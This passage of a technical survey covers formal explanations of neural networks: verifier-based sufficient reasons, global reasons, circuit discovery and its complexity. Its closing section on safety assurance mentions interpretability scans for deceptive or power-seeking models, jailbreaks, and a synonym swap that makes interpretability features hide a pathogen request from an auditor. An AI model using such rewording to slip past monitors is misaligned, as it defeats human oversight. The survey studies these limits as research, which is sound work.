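The next table compares the systems. Where a cell has two values, the first is for VeriX+ alone and the second is for VeriX+ after FAME. Boumazouza and colleagues measured both values on the same laptop, but the results in the other rows come from different hardware.

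| System | Network and data | ε | Queries | Average time | Average features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and Katz | digits, hidden layers of 30 and 10 | none | up to 784, plus pairs | 1-hour limit | up to 1.61 times the smallest |
| Bassan and colleagues | grid robot, 8 inputs per step | none | up to 112 | 1 s | 18 |
| VeriX+ / with FAME | digits, fully connected | 0.05 | at least one search per kept pixel | 13.9 s / 13.7 s | 280 / 224 |
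| VeriX+ / with FAME | digits, convolutional | 0.05 | as above | 56.7 s / 33.8 s | 160 / 114 |
| VeriX+ / with FAME | traffic signs, fully connected | 0.01 | as above | 56.2 s / 9.3 s | 313 / 333 |
| VeriX+ / with FAME | traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | as above | 185 s / 138 s | 338 / 322 |
| FAME alone | small photographs, residual network | 2/255 | bounds only | about 32 min | 548 or 783 of 1,024 |

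The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller and its running times as significantly shorter. On average, however, its explanations were larger for the fully connected traffic-sign network, and the time saved was negligible for the fully connected digit network.

All four networks in the VeriX+ rows are small, with about 20 ReLU units each. The two traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most common of 43 signs.

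Exact methods ran out of time or memory on the residual network in the last row, which has more than 4,000 ReLU units. A single round of FAME freed between five and six pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure. The figures of 476 and 241 probably cover different images, because the final step of the full procedure can only free more pixels. By either figure, more than half of the image stayed fixed.

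### When a query times out

Verifiers usually have a time limit for each query. If a query about removing a feature times out, the deletion procedure keeps the feature. The final set is still sufficient, because the procedure removes a feature only after the verifier proves that the decision cannot change. But the set may not be minimal, since some kept features could be unnecessary. The guarantee of sufficiency assumes that the verifier handles rounding errors correctly.

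Timeouts determine how large a network researchers can explain. De Palma and colleagues report that earlier methods could prove minimality only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units, not much larger than the networks of 2018. Their own image networks had about 230,000 units, the largest among the systems described here. With the standard definition and a limit of 60 seconds per query, they found no counterexamples in several hours of computation per image. The explanation for one digit covered much of the image, and they could not show that any particular pixel in it was necessary.

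They therefore proposed dividing the features into three groups. The decision provably stays the same when the "invariants" change, while changing any "counterfactual" feature can flip it if other features can also vary enough. The "unknowns" are features whose queries timed out. Later queries let the unknowns vary too, which enlarges the region searched and makes counterexamples easier to find.

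In one example, a small network classifies tumours from nine measurements. The standard method returns features 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier found a counterexample only for feature 6 and timed out on the other two. The new method returns 6, 8 and 9 as counterfactuals and 7 as unknown. This explanation is longer, but it separates features with a counterexample from those the verifier couldn't settle. On the large networks, FaVeX found counterfactual pixels, and for one digit they showed a recognizable change into another digit. These pixels are not necessarily part of every sufficient reason, since the counterexamples may depend on changes to the unknown pixels.

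Another option is to choose a model that is easier to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature. A verifier can examine each small network by itself, and the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features. This works because the features don't interact, which is also the models' main limitation.

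### Training a network to explain itself

A network can also learn to produce an explanation with its decision. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, the 2025 paper with the hardness proofs for real-valued inputs, Bassan and colleagues add a second output that gives each feature a score between 0 and 1. Features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed sufficient reason. During training, the network processes each input twice. The second time, the proposed features keep their values while the others change, and training minimizes

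prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The prediction loss penalizes wrong answers, the faithfulness loss penalizes a different decision on the changed input, and the size loss is the sum of the feature scores. Raising ξ gives shorter explanations that fail more often.

For images, an attack chose the changes to the other features, within ε = 0.12. The table shows the results.

| Dataset | Pixels in explanation | Explanations that survived the attack | Change in accuracy |
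|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |

Producing an explanation took a fraction of a millisecond, while Anchors averaged almost two minutes on ImageNet. However, training takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

None of these explanations is proven sufficient. An attack can miss counterexamples, so the survival rates are upper limits on the share of explanations that are sufficient within ε. On ImageNet, the attack found counterexamples to almost a fifth of the explanations. The explanations are not guaranteed to be minimal either. The very small sets may also reflect the network's robustness more than the reasons for its decisions, because training against attacks makes decisions more stable, and the empty set is sufficient for a fully robust decision.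 If the network is small enough for a verifier, a single query can check a proposed set, and the deletion procedure can then trim or repair it.

Bassan and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, a language model from 2018, on two text classification tasks. When a blank token replaced the free words, explanations for film reviews contained 29% of the text and preserved the decision in 98% of cases. For pairs of sentences, the figures were 39% and 96%. With random replacements, the explanations grew to about half of the text. These tests covered only particular replacements, so they are much weaker than a guarantee over all possible words.

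### The distance to current language models

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* says that verification queries don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models, although verifiers are improving quickly. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers, each with 49,152 nonlinear units in its feed-forward part, and it applies all of them to every token. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is about 4.7 billion units, about 20,000 times as many as in the largest image networks that De Palma and colleagues studied.

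Faster verifiers would not be enough for language models. These models turn each word into a list of numbers, and changing those numbers slightly usually doesn't produce another word, so a useful guarantee would have to cover replacing the free words with other words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten free positions can be filled in about 10^47 ways. Language models also multiply together values that come from different words, which makes the verifier's bounds looser.

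A written answer raises the same problem as the grid robot, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. The robot had eight inputs per step and at most 14 steps, but an answer can run to hundreds of tokens. Verification engines can give proven explanations for small classifiers and controllers. For medium-sized image networks, they can give explanations that are sufficient but often very large. Guaranteeing a sufficient reason for a current language model would require new methods as well as faster computation.

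## Explaining a whole model instead of one decision, from 2024

Verification engines explain one decision at a time, but someone auditing a bank's model may first want to know which features it uses at all. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied how hard this is to find out. They call a set of features S a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for the decision on every input:

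∀x, z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)

Anyone who knows the values of the features in S then always knows the decision. A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can flip the decision on every input:

∀x ∃z: f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x)

The only global sufficient reason for the four-feature network is the set of all four features, because changing any one of them can flip some decision. Changing x1 turns 0010 into 1010, changing x2 turns 0011 into 0111, changing x3 turns 1000 into 1010, and changing x4 turns 1011 into 1010. Each change raises the output from 0 to 1. Feature 3 is irrelevant to the decision on 0011, but it is needed to distinguish 1000 from 1010. The smallest global contrastive reason is {1,2}. Setting x1 and x2 to 1 gives output 1, and setting both to 0 gives output 0, whatever the values of x3 and x4.

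Other researchers use "global" differently. In *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025), a global sufficient reason is a condition that guarantees an input is assigned to a class, such as "x1 and x2 are both 1". A global necessary reason is a condition that every input in the class satisfies, such as "x1 or x2 is 1". The paper determines the complexity of finding minimal necessary reasons for several families of models and leaves sufficient reasons to future work.

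### Only one minimal set

A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. A short argument shows why:

1. If changing feature i alone flips the decision on some input, every global sufficient reason must contain i.
2. Let S be the set of all such features. If S were not a global sufficient reason, two inputs would agree on S but get different decisions. Turn one into the other by changing one feature at a time. The decision must flip at some step, so the feature changed at that step belongs to S. But the two inputs agree on S, which is a contradiction.

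The set S is therefore a global sufficient reason, and it is the smallest because every other one contains it. The deletion procedure finds S regardless of the order in which it tests the features. S consists of the features that Capdevielle and Cifuentes call useful, and every feature outside it is irrelevant to every decision.

The argument assumes that every combination of feature values is a possible input. If two features always had the same value, a model that used one of them would have two minimal sets, one with each feature.

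Bassan and colleagues also extended hitting-set duality. A global sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive explanation of every decision, and a global contrastive reason shares a feature with every sufficient reason. A model can have several minimal global contrastive reasons, however. The four-feature network has three: {1,2}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}.

### When the whole model is easier to explain

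Each cell in the table gives the complexity for one decision, then for all decisions. Π2p is the counterpart of Σ2p for no answers.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P / P | P / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason this small? | NP-complete / P | P / coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete / coNP-complete |
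| Is this feature irrelevant? | P / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π2p-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |
| How many completions keep the decision? | P / P | #P-complete / #P-complete | #P-complete / #P-complete |

For networks, a smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for the whole model than for one decision, because each feature can be checked separately instead of searching over sets of features. The check is whether changing that feature alone can ever flip the decision. A verifier can do this with two copies of the network that receive the same input except for that feature. An image with 784 pixels takes 784 queries, which can all run at once because none depends on another's result. But each query must cover every possible image, so it may be much slower than a query about one image with most of its pixels fixed.

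For decision trees, the global algorithm compares pairs of leaves. A set S fails if two leaves with different outputs have paths that agree on every feature of S that both test. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 499,500 pairs, so checking them all is fast. Bassan and colleagues state the result for free decision diagrams, but a diagram whose branches merge can have exponentially many paths, so their algorithm is fast only for trees. The table therefore lists trees. For trees, finding irrelevant features is easy even for a single decision.

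Linear classifiers are harder to explain globally than for one decision. For one decision, the fixed features have known values, and the worst case for the others is easy to find. A global reason has to work for every combination of the fixed features' values. Suppose three features are worth 3, 5 and 9 points, a fourth is worth half a point, and the output is 1 when the total is at least T + 1/4. The fourth feature matters only if some selection of the other three adds up to exactly T. It matters for T = 8, because 3 + 5 = 8, but not for T = 10. The first three features are therefore a global sufficient reason only if no selection of them adds up to T, and checking this kind of condition is coNP-complete in general. As before, the proof depends on large weights.

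The interpretability writer Christoph Molnar had argued that a linear model's weights help explain single decisions but may not explain the model's overall behaviour. Bassan and colleagues see their result as support for this view. They point out that adding hidden layers to a linear classifier makes three of the local questions harder but doesn't change the complexity class of the global versions.

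A strict global reason is often uninformative even when it is easy to compute. It includes every feature that can change the model's decision on even one input, however unusual, so it may include nearly all of them.

### Averaging over inputs

Bassan and colleagues relaxed the requirement in 2026, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Their measure starts with a random input x and redraws the features outside S, given the values of those in S. The global value v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same:

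v(S) = E_x [ Pr_z ( f(z) = f(x) given that z agrees with x on S ) ]

A set S is a global δ-sufficient reason if v(S) is at least δ. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the four-feature network has the following values.

| Features fixed | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none, or {4} | 17/32 |
| {3}, or {3,4} | 18/32 |
| {1}, or {2} | 21/32 |
| {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, or {2,4} | 22/32 |
| {1,3,4}, or {2,3,4} | 24/32 |
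| {1,2} | 26/32 |
| {1,2,3}, or {1,2,4} | 28/32 |
| all four | 1 |

Fixing another feature never lowers v. For example, fixing feature 3 lowers the probability of keeping the decision on 0011 from 5/8 to 1/2. But across all 16 inputs, it raises the probability by 1/8 for ten and lowers it by 1/8 for six, so the average rises from 17/32 to 18/32, or 9/16.

The proof looks at a group of inputs that agree on S. If a share p of the group gets output 1, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group into two parts, with shares w0 and w1 of its inputs. If p0 and p1 are the shares of output 1 in the two parts, the probability rises by

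2 × w0 × w1 × (p1 − p0)²

which is never negative. For feature 3, both parts contain half the inputs, p0 is 1/4 and p1 is 1/2, so the rise is 1/32. The proof works for any distribution of inputs, including one with dependent features.

This makes the deletion procedure reliable again. With δ = 0.8, it can remove feature 4, which leaves a value of 28/32, and then feature 3, which leaves 26/32, or about 0.81. Removing feature 1 or 2 as well would lower the value to 21/32, so the procedure returns {1,2}. No smaller subset of {1,2} can reach 0.8, because removing more features never raises the value.

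When exceptions are allowed, the minimal set is no longer unique. Suppose a model takes the majority of three 0/1 features. Fixing any two gives a value of 3/4, and fixing one gives 5/8, so for δ = 0.7 each of the three pairs is a minimal set. For majorities of more features, the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially.

A set with a high average can also fail on particular inputs. The set {1,2} has a value of about 0.81, but it keeps the decision for the input 0111 with probability only 1/4.

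### Minimal reasons from a dataset

For a decision tree with independent features, v is easy to compute, so finding a minimal global δ-sufficient reason takes polynomial time, but finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason for a single decision is NP-hard.

Computing v over all inputs is #P-hard for a network, so Bassan and colleagues use a fixed dataset instead. After running the model once on each row, one can compute v for any set of features by grouping the rows that agree on those features. This gives a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including a large network. With 784 features, a single pass of the deletion procedure computes v 784 times. Finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason for one decision remains NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles, even on such a dataset.

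However, the guarantee covers only the dataset. An input outside it might agree with a row on every chosen feature and still get a different decision. A small dataset can also make useless features look sufficient. If the chosen features distinguish every row from every other, each row agrees only with itself, so v is 1 whatever the model does. For example, among 10,000 rows of independent random bits, any given 30 features have a more than 95% chance of distinguishing all the rows, even if the model ignores those features.

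### Approximating the smallest set

A greedy algorithm looks for a small set rather than a minimal one by starting with no features and repeatedly adding the feature that raises the value most. How well this works depends on how the gains change as the set grows. A function is submodular if a feature's gain never increases as other features join the set, and supermodular if it never decreases.

Bassan and colleagues proved that v is supermodular if the features are independent. In the four-feature network, feature 4 adds nothing to v if it is fixed first, 2/32 if it is fixed after features 1 and 2, and 4/32 if it is fixed after features 1, 2 and 3. For contrastive reasons, the corresponding measure is the probability that redrawing the features in S changes the decision. This measure is submodular. It equals one minus the value of v for the features outside S, so a feature adds most to it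 when redrawn first.

For submodular functions, a theorem from 1982 bounds how far the greedy algorithm can be from the best answer. On a fixed dataset D with independent features, the greedy algorithm finds a contrastive reason that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor proportional to ln |D|, where |D| is the number of rows. The factor for sufficient reasons has an extra term that depends on how much the features' gains vary. Bassan and colleagues call both factors constant because they don't grow once the dataset is fixed.

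They also proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest explanation of a single decision within a bounded factor, even if the dataset has just one row. For contrastive reasons, suppose the input is all zeros, the row is all ones, and changed features take their values from the row. Choosing which features to change then means choosing an assignment of 0s and 1s, so an algorithm that finds any explanation, even a very large one, can solve a satisfiability problem. For sufficient reasons, the bounded factor must be one that doesn't grow with the number of features n, because the set of all n features is always sufficient and is at most n times larger than the smallest sufficient set.

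The positive result is weaker than this contrast suggests, because a small dataset rarely has independent features. Independence requires every combination of the features' values to occur in the dataset, so k varying features need at least 2^k different rows. A dataset of 1,000 rows with independent features can therefore have at most nine that vary, and returning all nine would be a reasonable approximation. The method for finding minimal reasons doesn't have this limitation because it doesn't require independence.

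### Searching beyond the dataset

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that a dataset with many features covers a negligible part of the input space. They add that a greedy search can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. Fixing either feature alone leaves v at 1/2, the same as fixing a feature the model ignores, but fixing both raises it to 1.

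Their method assumes independent features and allows every combination of values. It looks for a set K of at most k features with the highest v(K), using a Fourier expansion, which writes the model as a sum of terms that each involve a particular set of features. If the two outputs are written as +1 and −1, the squares of the terms' coefficients add up to 1, and

v(K) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (sum of the squares for terms that involve only features in K)

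In the four-feature network, the constant term has square 1/16, so v is 17/32 when no feature is fixed. The terms for {1}, {2} and {1,2} have squares 1/4, 1/4 and 1/16, which raise v to 26/32 when features 1 and 2 are fixed. The formula also shows why v is monotone and supermodular for independent features. Enlarging K only adds squares to the sum, and a new feature adds more terms when K already contains more of the features it shares terms with.

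There are exponentially many terms, so the algorithm decides feature by feature which ones could be large. At each step, it runs the model on pairs of inputs to estimate the sum of the squares of the terms that match the choices so far, and drops groups whose sum is too small. Few groups can remain, because the squares of all the terms add up to 1. The algorithm then selects features from the large terms it found.

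With high probability, the resulting set has a value within ε of the best possible. If each feature has at most c values, the running time is polynomial in the total number of features and in (ck/ε)^k. With two-valued features, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, (ck/ε)^k is ten billion, so the guarantee is practical only for very short explanations or a large ε. Koriche and Bounia report that in tests on neural networks, their method found the best set more often than a greedy search did, especially when they allowed larger sets.

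## Finding circuits inside a network, from 2024

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network in terms of its internal parts, whereas sufficient reasons and Shapley scores explain it in terms of its input features. Many researchers in this field start from the hypothesis that each of a network's abilities comes from a small group of neurons. Such a group, with the connections among its members, is called an internal circuit, and the search for one is called circuit discovery. For example, researchers have looked for the parts of the language model GPT-2 that let it determine whether one number is greater than another.

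Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that finding a smallest circuit is NP-hard, even when the whole network is known. Being able to read and change every value in an artificial network, which researchers can't do in a brain, is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't make this search easy. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions about circuits.

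### Removing and replacing neurons

To test a candidate circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network and check whether the output stays the same. Ablation usually means setting the other neurons to zero. Critics object that zero is an arbitrary value that a neuron might never take in normal use. Other methods give each neuron its average value or, in patching, the value it had on a different input.

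On the input 1111, the four-feature network has h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0, and the output is 1. Either h1 or h2 alone keeps the output at 1 when all the other hidden units are set to zero, so each is a smallest sufficient circuit for this input, counting only hidden units. Removing just one of them leaves the output at 1, so the smallest set whose removal changes the output is {h1, h2}.

A circuit for all inputs needs all three hidden units, since only h1 is on for 1100, only h2 for 0111 and only h3 for 1010. A test on only some inputs can miss this. For example, h1 alone gives the right output on all eight inputs where x1 equals x2, but it is wrong on 0111 and 1010. Researchers call it an interpretability illusion when a circuit looks faithful, meaning that it behaves like the network, but does so only on the inputs used to test it.

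Patching can also show which neurons drive an output. The network outputs 0 on the input 0011, but copying in the value of h1 from the input 1100 changes the output to 1. The patching problem is to find a small set of neurons such that copying their values from one input makes the network give that input's output on every input in a given list.

A simpler problem is to find "gnostic" neurons, which respond to one set of inputs and not to another. For example, the neuron h1 outputs 1 on 1100 and 1101 but 0 on 0111 and 1010.

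### The complexity of each question

The table gives the results of Adolfi and colleagues for fully connected ReLU networks. The fourth column covers the case where the network's depth, its weights and the permitted number of neurons, k, are all treated as small parameters.

| Question | One input or a given list | All inputs | With small parameters | Can one approximate the best answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
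| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete | W[1]-hard | no |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p | W[1]-hard | no |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a given output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p | W[2]-hard | no |
| Do some k neurons include one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ2p | NP-hard, in Σ2p | W[1]-hard | no |
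| Does the output survive removing any k neurons of a group H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π2p | coW[1]-hard | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit (defined below) | P | open | not needed | not needed |
| Which neurons are gnostic? | P | open | not needed | not needed |

W[2] contains W[1] and is probably larger. Under standard conjectures, "No" in the last column rules out several kinds of fast algorithm: those that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set, those that always come within any percentage the user chooses, and randomized ones that are nearly always right. For sufficient circuits, these theorems don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

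The argument about a fixed number of neurons uses copies of a hard network. Suppose a method always found a circuit with at most ten more neurons than the smallest one. It could be run on 11 copies joined so that a circuit has to solve all of them. Ten extra neurons can't be spread across all 11 copies, so in at least one copy the method has found a smallest circuit.

### A clique hidden in a network

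The proof that smallest circuits are hard to find uses the clique problem of finding k mutually connected nodes. Take a graph with nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, and let k be 3. The network has four layers:

1. one input unit, which is 1;
2. a unit for each node, which copies the input;
3. a unit for each edge, which computes relu(a + b − 1), where a and b are the units for its two ends;
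4. an output unit, which gives 1 if at least three edge units are on.

In the full network, all four edge units are on, so the output is 1. The question is whether a circuit of at most eight of the ten neurons also gives 1. Such a circuit needs the input unit, the output unit and three edge units, which leaves room for three node units. An edge unit is on only if the circuit contains the node units for both its ends. The three edges must therefore connect just three nodes, so these nodes, here 1, 2 and 3, form a clique. Replacing one of these edges with 3–4 would require a fourth node unit, for a total of nine neurons.

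For a clique of k nodes, the output unit requires k(k − 1)/2 edge units, and the circuit may contain at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. A set of k nodes has k(k − 1)/2 edges only if every pair of nodes is connected. A fast method for finding smallest circuits would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly.

The same network shows that the problem is NP-hard when the circuit has to work on all inputs, because the only other input, 0, turns everything off in both the network and the circuit. The proof of Σ2p-completeness starts instead with a formula made of alternatives joined by "or" that is always true. The question is whether some k of the alternatives are enough to keep it always true. Each alternative becomes a pair of neurons that the circuit can keep or drop, so finding a small circuit means choosing alternatives and then checking them on every input.

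### Limits on depth and size

The clique network has four layers, one input, one output and weights of 1. Its biases and the permitted circuit size depend only on k. Keeping all of these small therefore doesn't make the problem fixed-parameter tractable unless the clique problem is too. Even for a circuit of only 20 neurons, there are about 4 × 10^61 ways to choose them from 10,000.

Limiting both the depth and the width of the network helps only because it limits the number of neurons, so one can try every circuit. This takes 1,024 runs for ten neurons and about 10^30 for a hundred.

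Asking about fewer neurons is more useful. About a million runs are enough to check whether an output stays the same whichever of 20 candidate neurons are removed, however large the rest of the network is. Finding gnostic neurons is easier still, since one only has to run the network on both sets of inputs and compare each neuron's values with a threshold.

### Circuits with one known breaking point

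Adolfi and colleagues also proposed settling for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The other neurons may be unnecessary. A binary search finds such a circuit for one input:

1. Put the neurons in any order. With none removed, the output is right, and with all removed, it is wrong.
2. Remove the first half of the neurons in the order and run what is left.
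3. If the output is still right, remove more neurons. Otherwise, restore some.
4. Keep halving the range until removing one more neuron changes the output from right to wrong. That neuron is the breaking point.

For the input 1111 and the order h1, h2, h3, removing h1 leaves the output at 1, but also removing h2 changes it to 0. The search returns {h2, h3} with h2 as the breaking point, although h3 contributes nothing. For a network with a million neurons, the search takes about 20 runs. Basing the order on the network's weights or gradients may give a smaller circuit, but this is not guaranteed.

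### How circuits differ from sufficient reasons

A sufficient circuit is like a sufficient reason, but made of neurons instead of features. A sufficient reason must hold for all values of the free features, whereas ablation sets each removed neuron to a single value. Checking a circuit on one input therefore takes only one run, and finding a smallest circuit is NP-complete instead of Σ2p-complete. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is also NP-complete when each free feature can take only one value.

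The other difference is that adding neurons to a sufficient circuit can break it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a small model of six components. Component v1 equals x2, v2 and v3 equal x1, v4 and v5 are 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and v6 is always 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of components are 1, which makes it equal to x2. The circuit {v1} is therefore faithful, but adding v2 makes it unfaithful.

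As a result, removing components one at a time can get stuck at a circuit that is too large. The table shows four degrees of minimality for a circuit drawn from n components.

| Kind of circuit | What breaks it | Example | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing one known component | all six, because of v1 | about log n |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component | {v1, v2, v3} | up to about n² |
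| Minimal | removing any group of components | {v2, v4} | n, if adding components never breaks a circuit |
| Smallest | no smaller circuit is faithful | {v1} | NP-hard to find |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} isn't minimal because v2 and v3 can be removed together. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a minimal circuit of any size can be found in polynomial time, even for one input, when adding components can break a circuit. So the usual gap between minimal and smallest explanations is certain to carry over to circuits only when adding components can't break them.

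### What heuristics find in language models

Heuristics do find circuits in language models. A well-known algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect on the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that, since this algorithm runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain reports that such circuits can contain many unnecessary parts, fail outside the inputs used to find them, and change with the search settings.

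The studies they cite, up to 2024, found that heuristic circuits were often unfaithful and that different methods often gave conflicting results. In 2026, Hadad and colleagues still described most circuit discovery methods as lacking rigorous guarantees of faithfulness. These failures fit the theorems, but they could also occur because a heuristic is poor or because a behaviour has no small circuit.

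The theorems apply most directly to searches for individual neurons, because transformers, the networks behind language models, contain fully connected networks as components. Many searches look for larger units, such as attention heads, which move information between words. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, which can form about 2 × 10^43 different sets. But a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard, as the binary search for quasi-minimal circuits shows.

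### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits that are guaranteed to be faithful throughout a region of inputs. They join the network and the candidate circuit into one model with a shared input. The verifier then checks whether their outputs always stay within a tolerance δ:

∀z near x: |circuit(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ

The algorithm removes a component only if the verifier proves that this still holds. Hadad and colleagues compared it with a version that tests only sampled inputs, using image networks from earlier verification research. The components were neurons for the digit dataset and convolutional filters, which each detect one pattern across an image, for the other datasets. The table gives averages over 100 circuits per dataset.

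| Dataset | Sampling: size | Sampling: faithful throughout the region | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The algorithm guarantees that every verified circuit is faithful throughout the region, whereas most of the sampled circuits failed this test. The verified circuits had only between one and three more components on average, but finding them took thousands of times longer than sampling, which needed less than a third of a second.

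A second guarantee requires the circuit to stay faithful for all the values that the neurons outside it can take as the network's input varies over a region. Depending on the dataset, 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting those neurons to zero or to their averages met this requirement. The verified circuits were of similar size and took 3 to 90 minutes to find.

This guarantee is closer to a sufficient reason, because the open parts can again take many values. It can also allow components to be added to a circuit without making it unfaithful. If the circuit is faithful whatever values the outside neurons take, a neuron added to it should only take a value that the guarantee already covers. Hadad and colleagues prove this under three conditions: both guarantees hold together, the region for the outside neurons includes the region for the inputs, and any values that neurons can take separately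 can also occur together. Removing components one at a time then gives a minimal circuit.

The last condition is hard to meet. The four-feature network violates it because, on 0/1 inputs, h2 and h3 can each be 1 but never both at once. If the condition fails, the circuit is still faithful but may not be minimal.

When adding components to a faithful circuit always keeps it faithful, hitting-set duality applies to circuits too. The counterpart of a contrastive explanation is a blocking set, a group of components such that every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. A smallest set that includes a component from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. For the input 1111, the only minimal blocking set among the hidden units is {h1, h2}, so either unit alone is enough.

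Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, removing components one at a time produced a circuit whose size matched this bound, which proves that no faithful circuit is smaller. The binary search was fastest but produced larger circuits, while the search based on blocking sets was slowest. All these methods depend on verification queries, which remain infeasible for current language models.

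### Are trained networks easier?

As with input explanations, circuits might be easier to find in trained networks than in the networks used in the hardness proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but say the evidence so far is against it. They consider worst-case analysis appropriate because little is known about which networks are easy, and because it shows what can be solved without further assumptions. They also argue that if trained networks have a helpful structure, researchers should identify it and design algorithms that use it.

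The experimental evidence is weaker than the theorems because it depends on how well particular heuristics performed. No one has shown that the networks in those experiments contain the hard cases from the proofs.

Redundancy is one structure that could help. If many circuits can produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them, but it is less clear which one explains the behaviour. On the input 1111, a search can stop at either h1 or h2. The h1 circuit computes the output from x1 and x2, while the h2 circuit computes it from x2, x3 and x4.

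## What explanation hardness means for AI safety assurance

AI developers hope to use circuit analysis as evidence that a model is safe to release, although verifiers cannot yet prove that a circuit in a current language model is faithful. Such evidence could form part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

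### What developers ask of interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would use it alongside their training methods, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He expects these scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. The company aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

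"High probability" and "most" allow exceptions. But Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. That is a claim about every possible input, the kind of claim the hardness theorems concern.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether interpretability tools help. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

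### The argument from hardness

The theorems suggest an argument that interpretability cannot provide assurance:

1. Assurance requires explanations that are faithful on all relevant inputs.
2. Finding or checking such explanations is intractable in general.
3. Therefore, no general procedure can supply them at a feasible cost.

Step 1 is stricter than the definition of a safety case, which requires only acceptable safety. How strict it should be depends on the severity of the harm. A model that answers a billion prompts a day and fails on one in a billion fails about once a day, which is tolerable if the failure is a bad recipe but not if it is help with a biological weapon. Attackers also search for the rare prompts that cause failures. For severe harms, assurance therefore needs something close to faithfulness on all inputs.

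Explanations that look faithful on ordinary inputs can change when someone rewords the prompt. Researchers often interpret a language model through a replacement network, which they train to imitate part of the model using features with readable labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give an example in which the features for a request indicate that it is about cultivating a pathogen. After a synonym swap, the features indicate workplace culture instead, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

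Ladner and Althoff measured how many of the 20 most active features stayed in the top 20 after a rewording. In the least stable case, a replacement network for GPT-2, changing one word reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, or eight or nine shared features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features. Some of this change may be correct, because the model's own predicted next word changed for 21% of the one-word edits.

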